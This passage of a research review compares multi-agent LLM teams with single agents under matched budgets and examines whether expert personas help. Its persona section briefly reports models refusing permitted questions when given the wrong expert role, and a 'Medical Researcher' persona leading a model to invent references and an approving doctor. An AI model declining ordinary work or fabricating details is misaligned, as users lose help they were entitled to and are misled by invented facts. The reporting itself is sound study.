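| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the best average from 500 tokens upwards. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and shrinks to 0.3 at 10,000.

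At a budget of 100 tokens, four of the five designs did better than the single agent, and debate beat it by 8 points. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning under any design. A good part of the gap also comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the budget is a guide rather than a hard limit. On FRAMES, its sequential team scored 65.4% and its single agent 36.8%, but by Google's count the team used 281 thinking tokens and the single agent 84. On the two open models, where the limit held, the best team led by only 2.6 points. Adding an instruction to the single agent's prompt to weigh several readings of the question first also closed some of the gap, raising its average over all models from 29.0% to 33.7%.

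The near tie at 10,000 tokens is also somewhat misleading, because the budget is a ceiling that the single agent never approached. On FRAMES, Qwen3 alone stopped after 1,307 thinking tokens on average and scored 26.3%, while the parallel-roles team used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. This favours the sceptics, since one agent nearly matched a team that did almost four times as much thinking. But a vote over several single-agent runs would have used the rest of the budget, and the experiment has no such baseline. The ensemble comes closest, though a judge chooses its answer.

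The results also differed between model families. With 10,000 tokens, the two open models scored lower on average in debate than alone (32.2% versus 35.2%), while the two Gemini models scored slightly higher (51.8% versus 50.1%). Gemini's budgets are hard to verify because the token counts Google reports can be nearly five times the length of the visible reasoning.

The single agent's lead over the sequential design at 1,000 tokens is too large to put down to luck. On the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a sequential team, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. The theorem suggests that teams lose information when they pass it on, but that explains only some of the 124 cases, because the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning in just 23 of them. Tran and Kiela attribute the other 101 to drift, as the team considered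 nearly twice as many people, places and other entities and strayed from what the question asked.

They then damaged the context on purpose, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens:

| Damage | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
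| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The sequential team led by more than 0.3 points only under heavy replacement or masking. Its largest lead, 2.5 points, is about 1.5 standard errors if the scores are independent, so it is at best weak evidence of a crossover. The damage also affected the model's own reasoning text, after it had finished thinking and before it answered. This is quite different from the long, messy sets of documents where defenders of separate contexts expect them to help.

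### One model playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026) describes a baseline that keeps the roles but uses a single agent. In most multi-agent systems, every agent is the same model with different instructions, so one copy can play all the roles in a single conversation, with the software adding each role's instructions when its turn comes.

The paper proves that this makes no difference to the output if the tools behave deterministically, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the model samples its words the same way in both systems. At each step, both systems then give the same model the same input, so they produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. However, the proof requires every agent to see the same history, which is true of a shared discussion but not of meta-prompting, where the experts see only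 what the coordinator sends them.

In the experiments, the separate agents often did receive less context, so the comparison is a fair test of whether separate contexts help. GPT-4o mini ran workflows from two automatic design programs on six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and question answering. Replacing the separate calls with one conversation lowered the average score by 1.2 points for workflows from AFlow, an existing program, and raised it by 0.4 points for workflows from OneFlow, the paper's own program. The largest single change was a loss of 3.7 points for AFlow on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Separate contexts helped little on these tasks, most of which have short inputs.

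The single model still played the roles, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. When run in one conversation, the two kinds of workflow averaged 2.4 and 4.1 points more than step-by-step prompting, and those gains could come from the roles, the order of the steps or the extra text.

One conversation should also be cheaper, because a model can reuse stored calculations for text it has already read. The paper estimates a total saving of about 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow, but these estimates are based on perfect reuse, which the researchers could only simulate for a commercial model. When they ran the open model Qwen-3 8B themselves, the time per problem hardly changed.

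In the same results table, the SPP baseline has scores identical to those of step-by-step prompting on five of the six benchmarks. This looks like a copying error, so the table doesn't provide evidence about SPP.

### Automatic teams against five votes

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that automatically assemble or organise a team of agents. Their baseline was a majority vote over five step-by-step answers. For GPT-5, the table compares that vote with whichever of the six did best. The costs include any search for a good design.

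| Benchmark | Vote of five | Cost | Best automatic team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.3% | $46 | 86.9% | $39 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed library) | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% | $126 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% | $1,288 |

Some of the other teams cost far more and scored lower. ADAS, which has a model write and test new designs, cost $832 on GPQA-Diamond and scored 85.2%. On HLE-Maths the teams had an advantage of 4.3 points, but that is only about seven of the 168 questions. Another system, MAS-Orchestra, reached 37.6% there for $147, not much more than the vote cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better on GPQA-Diamond with a team called DyLAN than with the vote (87.3% against 83.1%), and at a lower cost, though in a single run. The word "illusion" is therefore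 a little strong. Jwalapuram and colleagues also report the baseline's best observed score instead of its average, which favors the baseline.

Their inspection of the teams supports the computation account more directly. AFlow searches possible designs for one that scores well, and seven of its 14 final designs only ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is an existing method called self-consistency.

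DyLAN uses a general assistant and three experts. For GPQA-Diamond, the experts are a Theoretical Physicist, a Molecular Chemist and a Cellular Biologist. All four agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases with GPT-5 and in about 70% with GPT-4o. Jwalapuram and colleagues then replaced the experts with generic assistants. The system scored 54.41% with four generic assistants, compared with 53.40% with the task experts.

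This comes close to a direct test of the division-of-roles explanation, since only the roles change and the number of agents and rounds stays the same. The expert roles brought no visible benefit. But the two scores differ by less than two questions out of 166, so the generic assistants weren't meaningfully better, and a set of this size could easily miss a real benefit of a few points. All the agents also still worked on the whole question, so the result has little bearing on systems that give each agent a different part of the work.

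Sajjadi Mohammadabadi pooled nine studies, including this one, Tran and Kiela's, and several of the debate tests. Of 123 team results that had beaten a single answer, 53 no longer did better when the baseline was a vote. Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines that used a vote or a matched budget. The deficit was 1.2 points in the two studies that matched a resource directly: Tran and Kiela's, and one by Kim and colleagues on how the structure of a task affects agent teams. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average doesn't show how often teams help in general.

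### The defenders' reply

The best evidence against a pure computation account comes from Jwalapuram and colleagues themselves. They built a task that should suit a team, in which the model has to find several investors' trades among tables of share prices and work out who could have reached a profit target first. In the team they designed by hand, one agent reads the structure of the question, another extracts each investor's trades and prices, and a third does the calculations from those extracts alone. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote of five, which cost $478, and 96.5% with this team, which cost $555. Extra computation can't explain a gain of almost 40 points at such a similar cost. However, ordinary Python code passed the work between the agents and made the final comparison. The experiment didn't test a single model with the same code, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from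 separate contexts. The team also needed a capable model, since GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6%.

Defenders can also cite Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested 34 configurations of four methods on 1,000 exam questions with Llama 3.1 70B. With up to about 20 times the computation of one step-by-step answer, voting peaked at 68.7%, debate at 70.0% and mixture-of-agents at 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer, and further calls read all the answers to write a better one. Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept gaining, so large amounts of computation may need some structure to be useful. But the 2.7-point lead over voting is only about 1.3 standard errors if the scores are independent. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found mixture-of-agents 7.2 points behind voting on questions from the same benchmark. Even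 if the lead is real, it isn't evidence for roles, because every call had the same one, a "reasoning expert". The gain would have to come from reading other answers.

Separate contexts remain the more promising defence. The tests that favour a single agent mostly use questions that fit easily into one context, unlike the many web pages that Anthropic's subagents read. The data processing inequality does not guarantee that a single agent would use that much text well. But dividing up evidence that one model could have read alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In another experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. After a debate that took about 23,600 tokens, they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The agents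 shared all their private clues in few of the discussions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates failures to use evidence that the model received from failures caused by information missing from the messages, which are the only kind that better messages would fix.

Many users won't mind if extra computation explains the whole gain, because a team of agents is one practical way to turn money into a better result. Voting works only when a program can match the answers, so it can't merge five research reports, and a single agent that stops reasoning after 1,300 tokens can't use a larger allowance by itself. Several agents working at once can also finish sooner than one agent doing the same work. A hospital that could save thousands of dollars per case in medical tests, as in Microsoft's diagnosis study, would have little reason to hold the token budget fixed.

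## The case that task structure decides

Most of the equal-budget tests used exam problems and multi-hop questions, where the model has all the material it needs from the start, so they are weaker evidence about tasks in which an agent has to search, act and respond to what comes back. The one large win for a team in those tests came on a task that the researchers had built to split into parts. According to the third explanation, a team generally helps when the work divides into independent parts and does harm when each step constrains the next.

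Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The first version, published in December 2025, used four benchmarks. They added two more for the revised study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

### Five ways to arrange the agents

Kim and colleagues gave the same tasks to one agent and to four kinds of team:

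- A single agent works in one loop of up to ten steps. SPP would count as a single agent here, because all its personas share one output.
- In an independent team, three agents work without any contact. An aggregator joins their outputs but does not compare them or take a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents, reads their results and can assign more work, for up to five rounds.
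- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents send each other some messages.

The centralised team is the one that resembles meta-prompting. It is closer still to Anthropic's research system, since its agents use tools themselves.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, giving 180 configurations. Eight models ran on the two added benchmarks, giving another 80. Each configuration covered 50 to 100 tasks on the original benchmarks but 20 on the added ones.

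Kim and colleagues kept the task prompts and tools the same in every arrangement. They also report equal limits on total steps and an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their other figures don't fit equal budgets well. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, and single agents took 7.2. Their success rates were almost the same, but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the budgets as only approximately matched. Extra computation could therefore explain part of any gain by the teams, but a lack of computation is less likely to explain a loss.

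### Results on six benchmarks

These are average scores in percent. The entries marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes Kim and colleagues report, and the last two Terminal-Bench entries are averages of their scores for individual models.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
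| Workbench (email, calendars and other office work) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | about 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed library) | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 | 34.7 | not stated |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

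The paper's headline figures are relative changes. Centralised teams gained 80.8% on Finance Agent, or 28.2 points, and independent teams lost 70.0% on PlanCraft, or 39.8 points, so the loss is larger in points. The 9.2% gain for decentralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus is only 2.9 points. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average relative change was −0.3%.

The range is strong evidence that the task matters, since the same models in the same arrangements gained almost 30 points on one benchmark and lost more than 20 on another. It is weaker evidence that coordination helps, because independent teams gained about 20 points on Finance Agent without any. Most of the benefit there came from having three agents look for information and combining their findings. The study also has no baseline that gives a single agent several attempts, which might have gained much of the 20 points too.

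### A task that splits and a task that does not

Kim and colleagues print traces from both extremes. In one Finance Agent task, about a merger, the single agent searched the news first, then the company's regulatory filings, and spent its remaining turns on one lead after another without researching the merger broadly enough. In the centralised team, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at the filings and a third at the effect on operations. None of them needed another's results to do its part, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

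The PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. The single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. The centralised team had one agent do the crafting, which was the only necessary job, while another researched the recipe and a third checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

That trace mainly shows a task too small for a team. Crafting a wooden pickaxe is a better example of steps that constrain each other. It takes three planks and two sticks, and two planks make four sticks. With exactly five planks, an agent that knows the whole plan turns two into sticks and uses the other three for the head. If a separate agent, told only to make sticks, uses four planks, it completes its own job but leaves too few planks for the head.

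The number of hand-overs also matters. Suppose each one loses a necessary detail 10% of the time. Three agents that each report once to an orchestrator pass on every necessary detail in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases. A chain of ten steps with a new agent at each step has nine hand-overs, and it passes on every necessary detail in only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of cases.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this idea formally in *When to Use Subagents*. (They are not the Yuan and colleagues who reran the meta-prompting tasks.) They draw an agent's work as a graph in which each step is a point, and a line joins two steps if the later one would go worse without the earlier one. A "bridge edge" is a line whose removal breaks the graph into two pieces. A subagent can take over one of those pieces and needs only the information that crosses the bridge. In the merger task, each strand of research connects to the rest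 only through its final report. In the pickaxe task, the shared planks tie the steps together, so no bridge edge separates them.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods, using two models released in 2026. The multi-agent teams scored lower than the single agent in all 12 comparisons on command-line tasks and on writing a whole code repository from a description. They scored higher in 9 of 12 on research reports and everyday assistant tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three methods scored 5.2 points lower than the single agent on the command-line tasks and 12.3 points higher on the assistant tasks. Extra computation explains some of the gains, since the teams wrote about three times as much text as the single agent on the research reports. But they also wrote more on the command-line tasks, where they scored lower.

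Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score, but they set it partly by how much worse teams did, so it can't be used to predict which tasks suit a team. The score also barely differs between the extremes, at 0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft. Yuan and colleagues come closer to predicting this with their method, SAIGE, which creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge, before the outcome is known. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE raised the score on assistant tasks from 53.6% to 71.8% and stayed within about a point of the single agent on both kinds of coding task. This is the best support so far for the idea that structure is predictable, although it comes from the method's developers.

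Task structure may also affect speed more than success. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents that operate several computer screens in parallel. On tasks that could be divided, the longest chain of steps was less than half as long as when the same work was done in sequence. On serial tasks, the chain was barely shorter. Success rates were 46–48% on both kinds of task.

### The 45% threshold

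Kim and colleagues draw a second rule from their data, and applying it doesn't require judging a task's structure. Teams help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt when it scores above that.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a simple model that gives a reason to expect some such limit. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of agents is right, the next round changes that share by (1 − p)a − pb, which is negative whenever p is above a / (a + b). With a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, discussion starts to do harm at 44%, but with b = 0.05 the threshold is 80%. The threshold depends on how well agents correct each other, so it need not be 45% everywhere.

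The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. Single agents scored well below 45% on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, yet teams gained little on one and mostly lost on the other. On Workbench, where single agents did best, decentralised teams still gained 3.5 points. The largest gain and the largest loss fall on the sides of 45% that the rule predicts, but those two benchmarks also differ in task structure, so we can't tell from them whether the single-agent score or the structure matters.

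The strongest support is a check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the rule gave the right direction in 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. For each pair, however, Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams scored best. With only 20 tasks per score, the best of four will often beat a single agent by luck. Six of the models scored below 45% alone on Terminal-Bench, and all six are counted as gains. These models averaged 24.2% both alone and in centralised teams, the design most like meta-prompting, so a developer who had picked that design would have gained nothing on average. The check is more convincing above 45%, because the single agent usually beat the best of the four teams.

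Other studies suggest that some models may be too weak to benefit. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got steadily worse as the number of agents grew. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a small team of agents raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on Terminal-Bench by a relative 15.2%, but only 3.0% when the average was weighted by test. The accuracy of the smaller GPT-5 nano hardly changed with team size.

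### Tools and errors

Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination does more harm on tasks with many tools. They attribute this to a team dividing a fixed budget among its agents, which leaves each with too little to handle a complicated set of tools. The scores don't show this clearly. Workbench has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, and three of the four teams came within 4 points of the single agent. The heavy losses were on PlanCraft, which has four tools.

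The statistical evidence is a negative coefficient (−0.096) for the product of a system's efficiency and the number of tools. Efficiency means success divided by the relative number of turns, so single agents score highest on it. The negative coefficient means that efficiency matters less as the number of tools grows, which taken alone would favour teams. The coefficient is not significant (p = 0.205) when the analysis accounts for the dependence between results from the same benchmark.

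The third pattern concerns "error amplification", which the paper puts at 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. The proposed reason is that an orchestrator reviews the agents' work before combining it, while an independent team passes every mistake straight into the answer.

Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, so central checking was associated with fewer failures than no checking, but with about as many as a single agent had. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

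### What the regression predicts

The regression is an equation that predicts a configuration's score from 19 terms and a constant. The terms include the model's general ability, the number of tools and the measured costs of coordination. The part that produces the 45% threshold is

score = … + 0.250 P + 0.040 A − 0.236 P × A,

where P is the single-agent score and A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. Raising A by one unit changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236 P, which is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a raw score of about 45%.

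The threshold is less certain than that figure suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is uncertain too, and is no longer significant (p = 0.105) under the stricter analysis. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the coefficient of 0.250 remains significant under that analysis. But that coefficient only shows that models that do well alone tend to do well in teams. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

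They tested the equation's predictions by splitting the configurations into five groups and predicting each group with the equation fitted to the other four. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average score and 1 is perfect prediction. Squared errors were therefore 37% smaller than with the average guess, and the typical error was about 21% smaller. An equation with only model ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination improved the predictions very little. The first version of the study, which used four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513.

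Kim and colleagues also report that the equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model based on capability alone. Picking the best arrangement is easier than predicting scores, for which the equation's R² was 0.373. If the equation predicts 70% for a single agent and 50% for a team, and the true scores are 40% and 20%, both predictions are off by 30 points but the choice is still right. The equation had also been fitted to other models' results on the same benchmarks. A rule such as "use a single agent on PlanCraft, because it did best there before" might do nearly as well, and the reported comparisons don't include one.

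The equation predicted poorly on benchmarks left out of the fitting. It also chose the wrong arrangement for all three new models that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), although its predicted scores were off by only 7.7 points on average. It chose the hybrid team each time and predicted a score of 56.0%, but the hybrid teams scored 39–44%. The best teams, all centralised or decentralised, scored 48–50%.

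### Agents that serve users

In all six benchmarks, the agent receives a task and works alone. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the threshold in customer service, where a user supplies information bit by bit. It used τ²-bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. In the telecom tasks, the customer can also change settings on the phone, which is called dual control.

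Yang and Shi compared the benchmark's standard single agent with a centralised team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. Yang and Shi preregistered their plan and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. The team's token limit was four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation.

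The team did worse in 12 of the 13 model-domain pairs that passed the technical checks and tied in the other. The weighted average change was −28 points. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.3% to 10.7% on telecom tasks. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss.

Only part of Kim and colleagues' pattern held. Teams lost in all ten pairs where the single agent was clearly above 45%, as the rule predicts, but a rule that always favoured the single agent would have predicted those losses too. In the two pairs clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team that had lost by 22 points matched the single agent, but used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. The other team still lost by 10 points. The benefit of checking didn't appear either. Wrong changes to the database or other records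 fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations per system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It remains unclear whether the harm grows with the strength of the single agent. A plot of gains against single-agent scores can slope downward through luck alone, because when a single agent scores low by chance, its team's gain looks too large. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's strength on the other two domains. They estimated that the gain falls by 0.41 points for each extra point of strength, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68.

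The team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator was not given the descriptions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that did not exist. The database agent carried out only 25% of its orders exactly as written, while the registered plan required 90%. A fix raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment. The result also depended somewhat on the simulated customer. In the pair that had tied, the team showed a 10-point gain when a different model simulated the customer.

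As a further control, Yang and Shi had one agent follow the team's cycle of planning and review in a single context, under the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, this agent scored 36.0%, the standard single agent 34.0% and the team 12.0%. With GPT-5 nano, the scores were 27.3%, 32.7% and 19.3%. Planning and review did no clear harm by themselves, so the team's lower scores came from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the planner.

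Yang and Shi suggest that customer service is hard to divide because nobody knows the whole task at the start. Each customer reply can change what the agent should do next, much as using a plank changes what is left for making the pickaxe. This fits the structural explanation better than it fits the 45% rule, but they offered it after seeing the results.

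## Whether the persona itself adds anything

When a coordinator calls an "Expert Chess Analyst", the model gets a job title, an instruction to check a move, a fresh context and another chance to find the answer. Any of these could raise the score, but only the job title is a persona. The simplest way to isolate its effect is to put a persona in front of a single question and change nothing else.

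### Questions with a right answer

In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran such a test on six models. They used nearly 200 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions that also covers engineering and law. They asked each question 25 times to allow for variation between runs. The prompt told the model to act as an expert in the matching field, an expert in another field, or a layperson or child, or it gave no persona.

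Expert personas brought no consistent gain, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. Even a "physics expert" persona made little difference on physics questions, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. Asking for a toddler's answer lowered accuracy in four of the six models, and assigning the wrong kind of expert sometimes lowered it too. Some models given the wrong role declined to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts, citing a lack of expertise. A coordinator that picks its own experts runs the same risk because it can pick the wrong ones.

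So a persona can make a model do worse, but rarely better. One likely reason is that developers now train chat models to answer every question as a capable assistant. The 2023 argument for personas was that a question alone doesn't establish who should be answering it, and that is less true of a model trained this way. Lennart Meincke, one of the study's researchers, says people expected personas to help a lot at first, "but it matters less today".

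*Principled Personas* reports slightly better results for expert personas. It covers nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks totaling 21,575 questions. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78–100% of tasks. The worst case was Gemma 2 27B with a very narrow expert persona, which did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and significantly better on 11%.

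The average effects are small. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points with each step towards the right field (from an unrelated expert to a neighbouring one to a matching one) and by 0.8 points with each step towards a narrower speciality. A matching expert therefore beat an unrelated one by about 0.4 points, and an "expert in groups and rings" beat an "expert in math" by about 1.6 points.

Even the 1.6 points may not come from the role. Another model wrote the narrow personas after reading each question, so they can contain hints. For example, "Expert in the properties of the ceiling function" names the concept the model should use. On one task, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts the facts it learned in training. A sample persona for that task describes an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for doing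 the task. ExpertPrompting had the same problem, because its description of a physicist already explained the atom.

More surprisingly, scores also changed when the prompt gave the model an irrelevant detail, such as the name Alexander or a favourite colour. The changes were significant on 14–59% of tasks and usually for the worse, with the largest drops almost 30 points. These figures are for the worst of twelve names or six colours, so they exaggerate the typical effect. Even if names had no effect, the worst of twelve independent comparisons would show a significant drop about a quarter of the time. But names and colours also lowered scores on average, so chance does not fully explain the drops. An extra sentence about identity can evidently affect a model's performance whatever its content, so a fair test of an expert persona should include an irrelevant persona as a control.

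Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, ran that control on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote twelve personas, eight of them experts, each in a short, a medium and a long version. On the exam questions of MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but when prompted as a mathematics expert it counted nine ways to roll less than 3 instead of one.

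The results for five models show how much the choice of persona mattered. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended tasks in eight categories, and another model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | Average of all 12 personas | Matching expert | MMLU, no persona | Average of all 12 personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
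| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

On MT-Bench, the matching expert never beat the average persona by more than 0.04 points, so the personas' effect hardly depended on their expertise. On MMLU, every model lost accuracy with the matching expert, but the largest losses probably overstate how much knowledge the models failed to recall. Llama's social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably giving answers in a form the test could not parse.

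### Open-ended answers

Hu and colleagues argue that personas harm a model's recall of facts, which it learns in its first stage of training, but help with writing, format and tone, which it learns later. They report gains from long personas in five MT-Bench categories, including 0.65 points for extracting information from a text, and losses in coding, mathematics and the humanities. One writing task was to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The model's draft scored 7 without a persona. With a writing persona, the draft had a subject line, a greeting and specific questions about the report, and scored 9.

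The gains are less consistent than this account suggests. With a matching expert persona, Mistral-7B scored lower in all eight categories, and its writing score fell from 8.05 to 7.45. Llama's writing score also fell slightly. The clearest benefit was in safety, where a long "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on a set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. But that persona is close to an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of expertise. Hu and colleagues also built PRISM, a system that trains the model to reproduce its persona-style answers only where they seem to help. It preserved MMLU accuracy to within half a point in all five models.

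An expert role can improve some qualities of an answer and worsen others, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without an expert role, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer on six scales from 1 to 5. Answers averaged 4.38 with the best method of choosing a role and 4.39 without a role. The role raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed (4.05 without a role, 4.01 with one). The role slightly improved answers to requests for advice, for example about chest pain, but worsened explanations of concepts, such as how interest rates bring down inflation.

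The most detailed study of this trade-off starts from real requests. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected conversations in which users had told a chatbot to act "as a data scientist" or in some other role, and made a second version of each request without the role. They added the same formal instructions to both, such as "exactly 8 sentences" or no commas, and a program checked whether the model obeyed. A language model judged the rest against a checklist that did not mention the role. These are the scores without and with the persona for four of their eight models:

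| Model | Expert depth (1–5) | Procedural completeness (1–5) | All formal instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 3.78 → 4.58 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 3.89 → 4.40 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.16 → 4.35 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.05 → 3.82 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

One user asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it chose methods suited to rare events and warned that the usual fluid treatment for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. These changes improved the content. Another user asked for a search pattern for German salary data and forbade commas. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it broke the user's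 rule by adding an introduction and notes that contained four commas.

Obedience fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. The drop does not depend on a judge's preferences, and longer answers do not explain it. It is large for the addition of a few words, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

Personas also led to slightly more unsupported detail on average. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 cases from one model and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. In the most extreme example, the model refused to write a medical case study when it had no persona. As a "Medical Researcher" it wrote one, with references and an approving doctor that had no basis in the request. The average increase disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, which suggests that the persona leads the model to write more and that the extra text contains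 the unsupported claims.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Judges of open-ended answers give credit for a warning about fluids or a well-organised plan, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. A persona that changes what the model includes in its answers, without changing the model's knowledge, would raise ratings for depth but leave exam scores flat. The newer studies roughly show this pattern.

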